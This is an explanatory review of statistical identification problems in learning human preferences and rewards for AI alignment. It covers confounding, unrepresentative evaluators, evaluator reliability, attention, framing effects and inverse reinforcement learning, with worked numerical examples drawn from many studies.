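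Suppose doctors and patients use the same medical chatbot, which offers a technical answer and a plain answer to every question. The two groups have the same preferences, but doctors ask more specialist questions.

| Group | Specialist share of questions | Choose technical: specialist questions | Choose technical: everyday questions | Choose technical: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 70% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
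| Patients | 10% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

An analyst who sees only the last column would conclude that doctors like technical answers much more than patients do. The analyst could even get the direction of a difference wrong. If doctors chose the technical answer 20 percentage points less often than patients for each type of question, they would still choose it more often overall, 45% against 35%. Differences in the options can also mislead the analyst. If doctors phrase their questions more precisely and so get better technical answers, they will choose those answers more often than patients with identical tastes.

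This is confounding, in which a third factor is related to both the supposed cause and the outcome, so its influence looks like the cause's. Here, the type of question is related to both profession and choice. An analyst who records the type of question can compare doctors with patients within each type, but only if there is overlap, meaning that each type appears in both groups' data. If doctors asked only specialist questions and patients only everyday ones, the data would contain only two choice rates, 80% and 30%. Either profession or the type of question could explain the whole gap, and collecting more data of this kind would not show which.

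### Preference learning as a causal problem

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse comparisons in the way that statisticians analyse drug trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the evaluator's choice is the outcome. Each evaluator has a potential choice for every comparison they could face, but the data contain only the choices they made. The observed choice rate for a comparison equals the rate for the whole population under three assumptions:

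- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the evaluator's potential choice for the comparison they saw.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which comparisons people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
- **Positivity:** every comparison has some chance of appearing.

The paper concludes that differences in reward are then identified, since they can be recovered from the log odds of the choice rate. That holds only if everyone shares one reward function. Otherwise, the assumptions identify only the population's win rate.

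In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. Pooling the data then makes jargon look like the right way to answer niche questions, even for a layperson. If the developer knows who the experts are, the assumptions need to hold only within each group. Positivity within groups is called the overlap condition.

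Overlap can't hold for exact wording, because almost no text appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, determines the reward. Overlap then only requires every combination of features to appear in each group. But the analyst has to discover those features from the data, and omitting one that matters biases the results.

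Their first experiment shows that reward models judge trade-offs between two features less accurately when those features are highly correlated in training. They took AI responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the reward as a quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons, without revealing the scores. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the model was right on 64.5% of new pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. With a correlation of 0.9, accuracy on such pairs fell to 57.8%, although it was still 67.6% on pairs like those in training. The full dataset has a correlation of 0.63. If the score differences are normally distributed, the two features favor different responses in only 14% of pairs at a correlation of 0.9,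 compared with 50% at zero correlation. Because such pairs still occur, this is a problem of estimation, and more data would help.

The second experiment removes overlap. It uses the Anthropic data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which evaluators applied each objective to its own kind of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for each objective on the other kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often objective and prompt matched in 30,000 training comparisons, and compared three designs. The first takes the objective as an extra input. The second computes shared features of the text and has a separate output for each objective. The third adds a penalty if the objective can be predicted from the shared features. The table shows accuracy on mismatched prompts, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt from the harmlessness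 set.

| Matching prompts in training | Objective as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When training included no mismatched prompts, all three designs did little better than chance on such prompts, but reached 64% to 68% on matching ones. The more elaborate designs helped only when there was some overlap. The models also received each evaluator's objective, which real developers usually don't know.

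The direct remedy is to assign prompts at random. If doctors and patients in the earlier example each answered equal numbers of specialist and everyday questions, both groups would choose the technical answer 55% of the time. But people may have no interest in questions they would never ask. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Some conversations start with a preset prompt and others with the evaluator's own. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can check whether group differences persist when everyone answers the same question.

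Random prompts don't help if no response offers what some people want. For example, a bereaved person might want a reply that draws on their faith, but we can't learn this from their choices between secular replies. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses to each everyday prompt from each language model, at least one of the four reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across models. Asking each model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

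They also tested whether models could learn a given set of values from each kind of data. An AI judge chose the responses that best fitted those values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses beat their original versions little more than half the time, while models fine-tuned on the diverse responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

### Reweighting an unrepresentative pool

Random assignment controls what people see but not who takes part. Suppose half of a population is under 40, but 80% of a developer's evaluators are. Younger evaluators choose option a 70% of the time and older ones 40%, so option a gets 64% of all choices. Reweighting, or post-stratification, weights each age group by its share of the population, which lowers the figure to 55%.

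That figure is correct only if the people who take part choose like the people in their age group who don't. Suppose instead that half of each age group uses chatbots every day, and that these daily users like option a more and are three times as likely to take part. Daily users then make up three quarters of the evaluators in each age group.

| Share choosing a | Under 40 | 40 and over | Whole population |
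|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| True rate | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Rate among evaluators | 70% | 40% | 55% after reweighting |

The reweighted data show a majority for a, although the population would choose b more often. Reweighting can even increase the error. If 80% of the evaluators were 40 or over, the raw figure would be 46%, which is almost correct by luck, and reweighting would move it to 55%.

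The developer could fix the problem by recording daily use and reweighting by both attributes, but would need to know how common daily use is in each age group. Censuses record age and ethnicity, but not chatbot use. Reweighting also can't represent a group if nobody in it takes part. If the developer assumes nothing about non-participants, the kind of worst-case bounds Manski prefers would run from almost 0% to almost 100%, because evaluators are such a small part of the population.

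### Average differences between groups

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 language models in conversation. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, and reweighted the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, one model from the company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over.

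Some of the age gap may come from what people talked about. Participants chose their own topics, and the ranking method accounts for age, ethnicity and politics but not topic. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference can move a model several places. The census weights can't correct for differences between Prolific's members and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

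Groups differ in what they ask language models about. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how attributes such as age, gender and religion affected the choice of topic. Of these effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel.

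The prompts of different demographic groups still overlapped considerably. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote them were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample. Even people who asked the same question rated responses differently, so topic doesn't explain all the disagreement.

PRISM also shows why the choice of evaluators matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, the US population as a whole tended to be slightly better off than with a representative sample of 100, but non-white people were worse off. Even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

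Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided differences in topic by giving all groups prompts from the same pool. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses on five qualities. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings and are not differences in average score. They may partly reflect how people use the rating scale.

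The team then fine-tuned seven language models separately on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and used another AI model to score the results. Training on liberals' feedback improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' feedback. White participants' feedback improved it by 4.7 points more than Black participants' feedback, and women's feedback improved toxicity scores by 3.4 points more than men's. But members of the same group often disagreed. Within groups, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's feedback therefore reflects an average judgment that many women don't share.

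### How much attributes reveal about one person

Two groups can differ reliably on average even when group membership predicts individual choices very poorly. Suppose two groups are equally large, and one chooses option a 60% of the time and the other 40%. With enough data, an analyst can estimate the 20-point gap very precisely. But guessing each person's choice from their group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and group membership explains 4% of the variance in choices.

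Predictions based on a person's group may be poor because members have different values or because individuals waver in their answers. If a person's past answers predict their next answer better than their group does, members of the group must differ in some lasting way.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares how well a language model trained to predict people's answers does when given a person's recorded attributes, their past answers, a "value profile", or no information about them. A second language model wrote each profile by reading the person's past answers and describing the values that might lie behind them. The researchers tested the predictions on people whose answers they had not used in training.

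| Dataset | People | No information | Attributes | Value profile | Past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political and social opinions | about 10,000 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Whether a comment is hateful | 864 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |

Attributes helped much only with the opinion survey, mostly because they included people's political views. Political ideology alone raised accuracy there from 52.0% to 59.2%, whereas race raised it to 52.5% and sex to 52.1%. Ideology is itself close to a statement of values, so this gain is weak evidence that demographic background reveals people's values. On the opinion survey, the model needed up to 16 past answers to outperform its results with all the attributes, but for hateful comments, one past answer was more useful than all 18 recorded attributes.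 Results on PRISM were too noisy to rank the methods.

The toxicity data also suggest that the important groups may not be demographic ones. Sorting people into just two groups by value profile reduced the model's prediction error by 60% as much as using their past answers did. When Sorensen and colleagues used four groups, each had a similar demographic mix. The two groups differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language. This could be a difference in values or in the threshold at which people call something "toxic".

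Value profiles are easier to read and correct than a list of answers, but they contain no new evidence about the person. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same answers, and that the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily.

Nationality has the same limits as other attributes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, so differences in topic can't explain the results. Within every country, some people consistently preferred responses with traditional values and others preferred secular ones.

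*PLURAL* (2026) turns answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons for 20 countries, preserving differences both within and between countries. Training on this data reduced the gap between a model's answers and a country's average profile by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives. A model that matches a country's average profile can still suit many of its citizens badly.

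Developers who use language models to simulate evaluators risk exaggerating how much attributes matter. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in real US survey data, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks. Giving a model more attributes doesn't necessarily make its answers more realistic. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that an attribute can predict people's labels well and still make a model's labels less accurate, if the attribute's subgroups respond to the same words in opposite ways. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models attributes improved their predictions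 of survey answers on questions where people vary a lot, but worsened them on questions where most people agree.

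## Evaluators who differ in reliability, attention or bias

Groups with the same values can also appear to want different things because they turn those values into choices differently. Suppose doctors choose one treatment over another 88% of the time and patients choose it 62% of the time, or log odds of about 2 and 0.5. Doctors may prefer the treatment more strongly or answer more precisely. An analyst can't separate these two explanations using one person's choices, but can do so using several people's choices by assuming that they all share one utility function.

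### Shared utilities, different reliability

Under that assumption, evaluator i picks a over b with log odds β_i(u(a) − u(b)), where β_i is the evaluator's precision and u is the same for everyone. When two evaluators judge the same pair, the ratio of their log odds equals the ratio of their precisions, because the utility difference cancels. In the example, the doctors' precision must therefore be four times the patients'.

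Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a general version of this. They let β_i be zero, for someone who answers at random, or negative, for someone who tends to pick the worse option. Unlimited answers then identify everyone's reliability and all the utilities, up to a shift and a common scale, under two conditions:

- The comparisons connect all the options, leaving out those by evaluators who answer at random.
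- The other evaluators are linked by overlapping comparisons, meaning pairs of unequal value that two of them have both judged.

The common scale can be negative, which is a more serious problem than an unknown unit. Suppose three evaluators pick a over b 88% of the time and a fourth picks it 12% of the time. Either a is better and the fourth evaluator answers in reverse, or b is better and the other three answer in reverse. Both accounts predict the same answers to every question, and a system trained on the wrong one would learn to do the opposite of what people want.

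One known answer is enough to determine the sign. If the analyst knows that a is better than b, only the first account remains possible. Many crowdsourcing platforms already test workers on such "gold-standard" questions, but these cost money and aren't always available (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Finding the Signal in the Spam*).

Hosseini and colleagues instead assume that reliable evaluators outnumber reversed ones. Their method starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first training step follows the larger group. In simulations, it found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable evaluators and one reversed, and in none with one reliable and three reversed. When training started from large random rewards, the sign was right in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable evaluators out of four. The data fit both signs equally well, so which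 sign the method finds depends entirely on the starting point and the assumed majority.

When the assumption holds, reversing someone's answers can work much better than ignoring the problem. In a simulated robot task where one of four evaluators gave reversed answers, the method's success rate reached about 85%, while that of a standard method that trusted everyone equally stayed near zero. The theorem doesn't cover this test because the evaluators judged separate pairs, so only the shared reward model connected their answers.

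### When a minority looks unreliable

These methods can go wrong if evaluators also differ in their values. Suppose half the pairs that evaluators see compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and the other half compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. Everyone has β = 1 and values the accurate answer 2 units above the inaccurate one. Eighty percent of evaluators value the blunt answer 2 units above the gentle one, and the other 20% value it 2 units below.

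| Evaluators | Choose accurate | Choose blunt | True precision | Fitted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 88% | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| Minority (20%) | 88% | 12% | 1 | 0 |

A model with shared utilities fits best when its utilities match the majority's and everyone in the minority has a precision of zero. The minority agrees with the majority about accuracy but disagrees about bluntness, and these effects cancel out, so its members appear to answer at random. Their answers therefore don't affect the estimated advantage of bluntness, which is 2 units, although the population average is 1.2.

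An analyst who can link each person's answers could discover the mistake. Someone who answered at random would split evenly on both kinds of pair, whereas people in the minority choose the accurate answer 88% of the time in one kind and the blunt answer 12% of the time in the other. More generally, if people share one utility function, any two evaluators' log odds are proportional across all pairs.

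That test fails when the minority's values are the exact opposite of the majority's on every pair in the data. If evaluators saw only the blunt and gentle answers, a precision of −1 would fit the minority perfectly, and the model would count each of their votes for gentleness as a vote for bluntness. Repeating the same questions wouldn't help, but asking them to choose between accurate and inaccurate answers would, because people who usually choose the accurate answer are evidently not answering in reverse. This assumes that a person is about as reliable on questions of taste as on questions of fact. Gold-standard questions can't test reliability on taste directly, because questions of taste have no correct answer.

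Models of bias have a similar problem. In BARP, a model described by Shejole and colleagues, each evaluator has a bias for or against a group of items, such as job applications from women. Raising everyone's bias towards the group by 1 unit and lowering the utility of every item in it by 1 unit leaves all choices unchanged. We can therefore infer from the choices that one evaluator favours the group more than another, but not which of them is unbiased. In the formula, this bias is a taste weight on group membership, and whether a developer should correct it or respect it is a moral question.

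### Attention and default answers

Users who compare two responses in a chatbot have little reason to read both carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models a user as choosing model A's response over model B's with probability 1/2 + t(p − 1/2), where p is the rate at which attentive users choose A's response and t is the user's attention, from 0 to 1. A 60% choice rate could come from t = 1 and p = 0.6, or from t = 0.2 and p = 1.

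Cai and Li propose having experts label a few dozen examples to estimate p, which then reveals each user's t. Their main analysis assumes that p is the same for all users, so someone who pays close attention but likes the weaker model's style would look careless, as the minority did in the previous example.

Attention can also vary from one pair to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of choosing a over b as

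η_ab + β_ab(u(a) − u(b)),

where β_ab depends on how much attention the pair gets and η_ab is a default, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer. Suppose 55% of people choose a, which is log odds of 0.2. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | u(a) − u(b) | Attention β_ab | Default η_ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are almost equally good | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| a is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
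| b is better, but a looks more appealing | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Xing proves that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. Even if the analyst rules out defaults, any utilities that rank the more popular option higher in each pair still fit the probabilities. This ambiguity matters most for responses with serious but well-hidden flaws, such as a fluent medical answer that recommends the wrong dose.

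Uneven attention can put a learned ranking in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose options a, b and c have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that b is better than c and choose it 88% of the time, but a's advantages are subtle, so they choose a over each of the others only 60% of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, b wins 64% of its comparisons and a wins 60%. A standard reward model ranks the options by these win rates, so it puts b first. The sign estimator, which follows the majority on each pair, would put a first.

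Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in LM Arena votes. In about 15,000 votes on 32 AI models, the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Sampling error alone would leave 2.5% on average. The excess is unlikely to be chance, but a mixture of people with different values would cause the same misfit.

Measurements of how people reach their answers can provide some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in closeness between the bars each time. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of this gap, but response times were informative, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Like a default option, a bar that people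 looked at longer was more likely to be chosen. An extra second of looking went with about the same rise in the odds as one extra step of true quality, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

Xing concludes that analysts need response times to separate close calls from hidden differences. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nothing about the bars was hidden. Someone who misses a flaw in a medical answer may take as long as someone who faces a real tie, or may answer quickly and confidently. A more direct test would point out the possible flaw to a random half of the evaluators. If they choose differently from the other half, the flaw was hidden, provided the hint informs them rather than just telling them what to pick.

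### Options that people overlook

Economists study a more extreme form of inattention, in which people never consider some of the available options. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone considers at least a minimum number of options and picks the one they prefer. Which options people consider can depend on their preferences in any way.

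Suppose 50% of people choose *a* from a menu of three, 30% choose *b* and 20% choose *c*, and everyone considers at least two options. Nobody can choose their least favourite, so at most 50% rank *a* last, at most 70% rank *b* last and at most 80% rank *c* last. But the share who rank *a* first could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because everyone who chose *a* may have overlooked something better and everyone who chose *b* or *c* may have overlooked *a*. If people might consider just one option, the choices are compatible with any distribution of rankings.

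With only two responses to compare, the analyst has to assume a limit on how many people read just one. If 60% choose response a and at most 20% read only one response, between 40% and 80% prefer a, assuming no other mistakes. The range narrows to between 50% and 75% if each person has at most a 20% chance of reading only one, whichever response they prefer.

Stronger assumptions about utility make the bounds more useful. Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount they would pay towards a claim. They assumed that households maximise expected utility and consider at least three deductibles, and that households with the same observed characteristics differ only in risk aversion. Low risk aversion could then explain the choices, but only if more than three in four households had overlooked some deductibles or never had the chance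 to choose them. Earlier studies had often reported implausibly high risk aversion. An analyst who wrongly assumes that people consider every option can mistake an overlooked option for a rejected one.

Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, use choices from several menus and don't assume a formula for utility. They make two assumptions:

- The mix of preference orders is the same for every menu.
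- Among people with the same preference order, the share who consider exactly a given set of options never rises when the menu gets longer.

Either assumption alone fits any data, but some data contradict the two together. Under these assumptions, we can infer something about preferences if adding an option makes an existing one more popular. For instance, if more people choose a after c is added to the menu, a can't be everyone's least favourite.

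If people may overlook options, and adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, we can learn nothing about preferences from the choice frequencies. In the earlier example with three options, those frequencies identified the share of people with each of the six preference orders. Once we allow for overlooked options, any mix of the six orders fits the same frequencies.

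Kashaev and Aguiar can still use linear programming to bound how many people would have chosen something better with full attention. To learn more, researchers have tracked people's eye or mouse movements, or asked them which options they considered.

### Framing effects

Some people's choices depend on how the options are presented. For example, many employees join a pension scheme if their employer enrols them automatically but not if they have to sign up. An analyst can't infer their preferences directly from these inconsistent choices. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the people who choose the same thing either way.

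Suppose an employer randomly decides which employees have to sign up and which are enrolled automatically. Suppose also that half the employees are under 40, and that nobody who would have signed up opts out because they were enrolled automatically.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join if they must sign up | 20% | 72% | 46% |
| Stay if enrolled automatically | 80% | 92% | 86% |
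| In the scheme either way | 20% | 72% | 46% |
| Out of the scheme either way | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Follow the default | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of consistent choosers who want the pension | 50% | 90% | 77% |

Each employee faces only one arrangement, so the analyst can't tell who is consistent, but can use the two participation rates to work out how many are. Among consistent choosers, 77% want the pension. This overstates support among all employees, because younger employees are less keen on the pension and more likely to follow the default. Applying the rate among each age group's consistent choosers to its default followers gives an overall estimate of (50% + 90%)/2 = 70%.

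The 70% figure depends on the assumption that people of the same age who follow the default want the pension as often as those who choose consistently. This may well be false, because people with weak preferences are probably easier to sway, and young employees who can't afford the contributions may also be the ones with no time to fill in a form. If only a quarter of the younger default followers want the pension, support among under-40s is 35%, and the overall figure falls to 62.5%. Without the assumption, the data show only that between 46% and 86% of employees want the pension. Recording income and workload would make the assumption more plausible, but the choices alone can't confirm it.

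Even the consistent choosers may be wrong about what is good for them, for example if they misunderstand the scheme under both arrangements. The same method could apply to chatbot comparisons, with the order of the two responses in place of the default. We would have to assume that evaluators who pick whichever response comes first have the same preferences as similar evaluators whose choices don't depend on the order.

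### Answers that express no preference

All these methods assume that people have a preference to recover. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many answers don't express one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often give an opinion on issues they have never thought about, then give a different one months later. Other people form a judgement only when asked, and it depends on what the question brings to mind.

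The team looked for such answers in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When a participant scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. The team examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the text was identical, and judged that 25 involved no real preference and 14 involved one formed on the spot. Because the team chose only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't apply to answers in general.

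PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors like these would not average out in a larger sample.

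This evidence is stronger against scores than against comparisons. A person who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next may still reliably prefer a good answer to a bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can reflect a weak preference, as when someone chooses a over b in 75% of contexts. Random utility models would treat the choices this way, but they would treat someone who has no preference and just picks the first response most of the time the same way. Repeating questions in a random order, with an option to abstain, would help to tell these two people apart.

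Consistent answers can also measure the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "kind". In PluriHarms, a person who rates almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Dropping inconsistent raters could therefore remove people with moderate or permissive views along with people who have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

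## Inferring goals from actions over time

People who never answer a comparison question still leave long records of what they do. These records are harder to interpret than answers because people choose actions partly for their later consequences. Someone who takes a dull job may enjoy it or may want the promotion it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a sequence of actions by a person, called the demonstrator, to infer a reward function, which gives the utility of each action in each situation.

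Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved its measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, often to predict how people would respond to a new policy, such as a lower tax on cars. Those predictions have to hold in conditions that nobody in the data has faced, whereas a route planner mostly needs to work on roads people already use.

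### Why one person's behaviour fits many rewards

In the standard model, a person in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with known probabilities. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience: a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Let v(s) be the value of being in state s, including everything that follows. The total value of an action is then

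Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)].

A noisily optimal demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ is the amount of noise, the inverse of choice precision. This is the logit model again, with the future included in the utilities. In this model v(s) = λ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ), summing over the actions, so the probability of choosing a is

π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ).

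Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The first term on the right depends on how often the person takes the action. The other two compare the value of the current state with the discounted value of the next one. Unlimited observation reveals π and the probabilities of moving between states, but not v. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that putting any function v into this formula gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, even if we know γ and λ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

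Suppose someone lives in town or on the coast and decides each year whether to stay or move. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Wherever they are, they choose the coast for the next year 73% of the time, which is log odds of 1. The table shows three of the reward functions that fit these choices, each shifted by a constant so that the reward for staying in town is zero.

| v(coast) − v(town) | Stay in town | Move to coast | Stay on coast | Move to town |
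|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −4 |

In the first row, the person likes choosing the coast and does not care where they will be afterwards. In the second, they enjoy every year they start on the coast, whatever they do next. In the third, they love moving to the coast, dislike living there, and find leaving even worse. If a law made everyone settle in one place for good, the person would be better off on the coast under the first two reward functions, at 1 or 2 units a year against 0 in town, but better off in town under the third.

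If we assume that the reward depends only on where the person is, and not on what they do there, only the second row remains. Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. Data can sometimes refute the assumption. If the person moved to the coast 73% of the time but stayed there 88% of the time, no reward of this form would fit, perhaps because the person dislikes moving itself.

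The formula also produces a reward for any value of γ and any beliefs about what each action leads to, so behaviour alone can't reveal a person's patience or beliefs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the analyst left out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed will appear to dislike bridges if the model omits that belief.

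### Several demonstrators

A second person with the same reward function but different patience can help identify the correct row of the table. Suppose this person has γ = 0.9. Their log odds of choosing the coast are then 1 + (0.9 − 0.5)k, where k is the unknown difference v(coast) − v(town). Under the three rows, this person would choose the coast 73%, 86% and 35% of the time, respectively. If the actual figure is 86%, k must be 2, and the second row is correct.

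In general, each demonstrator's behaviour gives a formula for the same reward, and setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for every combination of state and action. The unknowns are the two demonstrators' values for each state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of probabilities that action a leads from each state to each other state in the two demonstrators' environments. For every action, write the block

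[I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ],

where I is the identity matrix, and stack the blocks on top of one another. With n states, the behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. A rank of 2n is impossible because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. With three demonstrators the required rank is 3n − 1, and the condition extends to any number of them in the same way.

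In the town and coast example, n is 2 and the rank is 3, so the condition holds. It would also hold if the two people were equally patient but half of the second person's attempts to move failed. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair.

Even when the condition holds, it can be of little use. If the second person had γ = 0.51, we would find k by dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in their log odds would become an error of 5 in k. The method also requires knowing how noisy each person's choices are. A patient person who followed the first row would also choose the coast 86% of the time if their choices were 1.8 times as precise.

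Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment has a feature that changes regardless of what people do, some rewards cannot be identified however many people we watch. For example, someone who gets 5 extra units of reward from every sunny day makes the same choices as an otherwise identical person who doesn't care about sunshine, provided sunshine doesn't change how much they like each activity relative to the others.

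All of this requires the demonstrators to share a reward function. With 100 states and four actions, a reward function has 400 unknown numbers, and one person's behaviour gives us 300 independent facts about them, which leaves 100 numbers free. A second person with the same reward function gives us another 300 facts about the same 400 numbers, but a second person with different values also adds 400 new unknowns, which leaves 200 free. If reward functions could differ, we also couldn't tell whether the person who chooses the coast 86% of the time is more patient or just likes the coast more.

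One remedy is to observe each person in more than one environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest following the same person as their environment changes, for instance before and after a new railway opens. This works if the person's values stay the same and they have had time to adapt to the change.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Like the zero point and scale of one evaluator's utilities, this missing information is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues call the reward changes that come from altering v "potential shaping". These changes cancel out over time because any value an action gains now is subtracted from later steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every reward function that fits a noisily optimal demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and γ stay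 the same. An assistant that plans for our coast lover under present conditions could therefore use any row of the table.

Mistakes are informative here too, because a demonstrator who always acts optimally shows us the best policy but generally not how the others compare. We then wouldn't know what to do if the best policy became unavailable.

Even a tiny change in the environment removes the guarantee. Suppose a commuter's bus is late on 1% of days. If we add 99 units to the reward for a late bus and subtract 1 unit from the reward for a punctual one, the average reward for taking the bus stays the same, and so does the commuter's behaviour. But if the bus becomes late on 2% of days, the altered reward makes taking it 1 unit better on average. Multiplying both reward changes by 100 would make it 100 units better. Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes, as here,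 any difference in the transition probabilities allows the learned reward to be as wrong as their measure of distance permits. So does any difference in γ, if actions affect what happens next.

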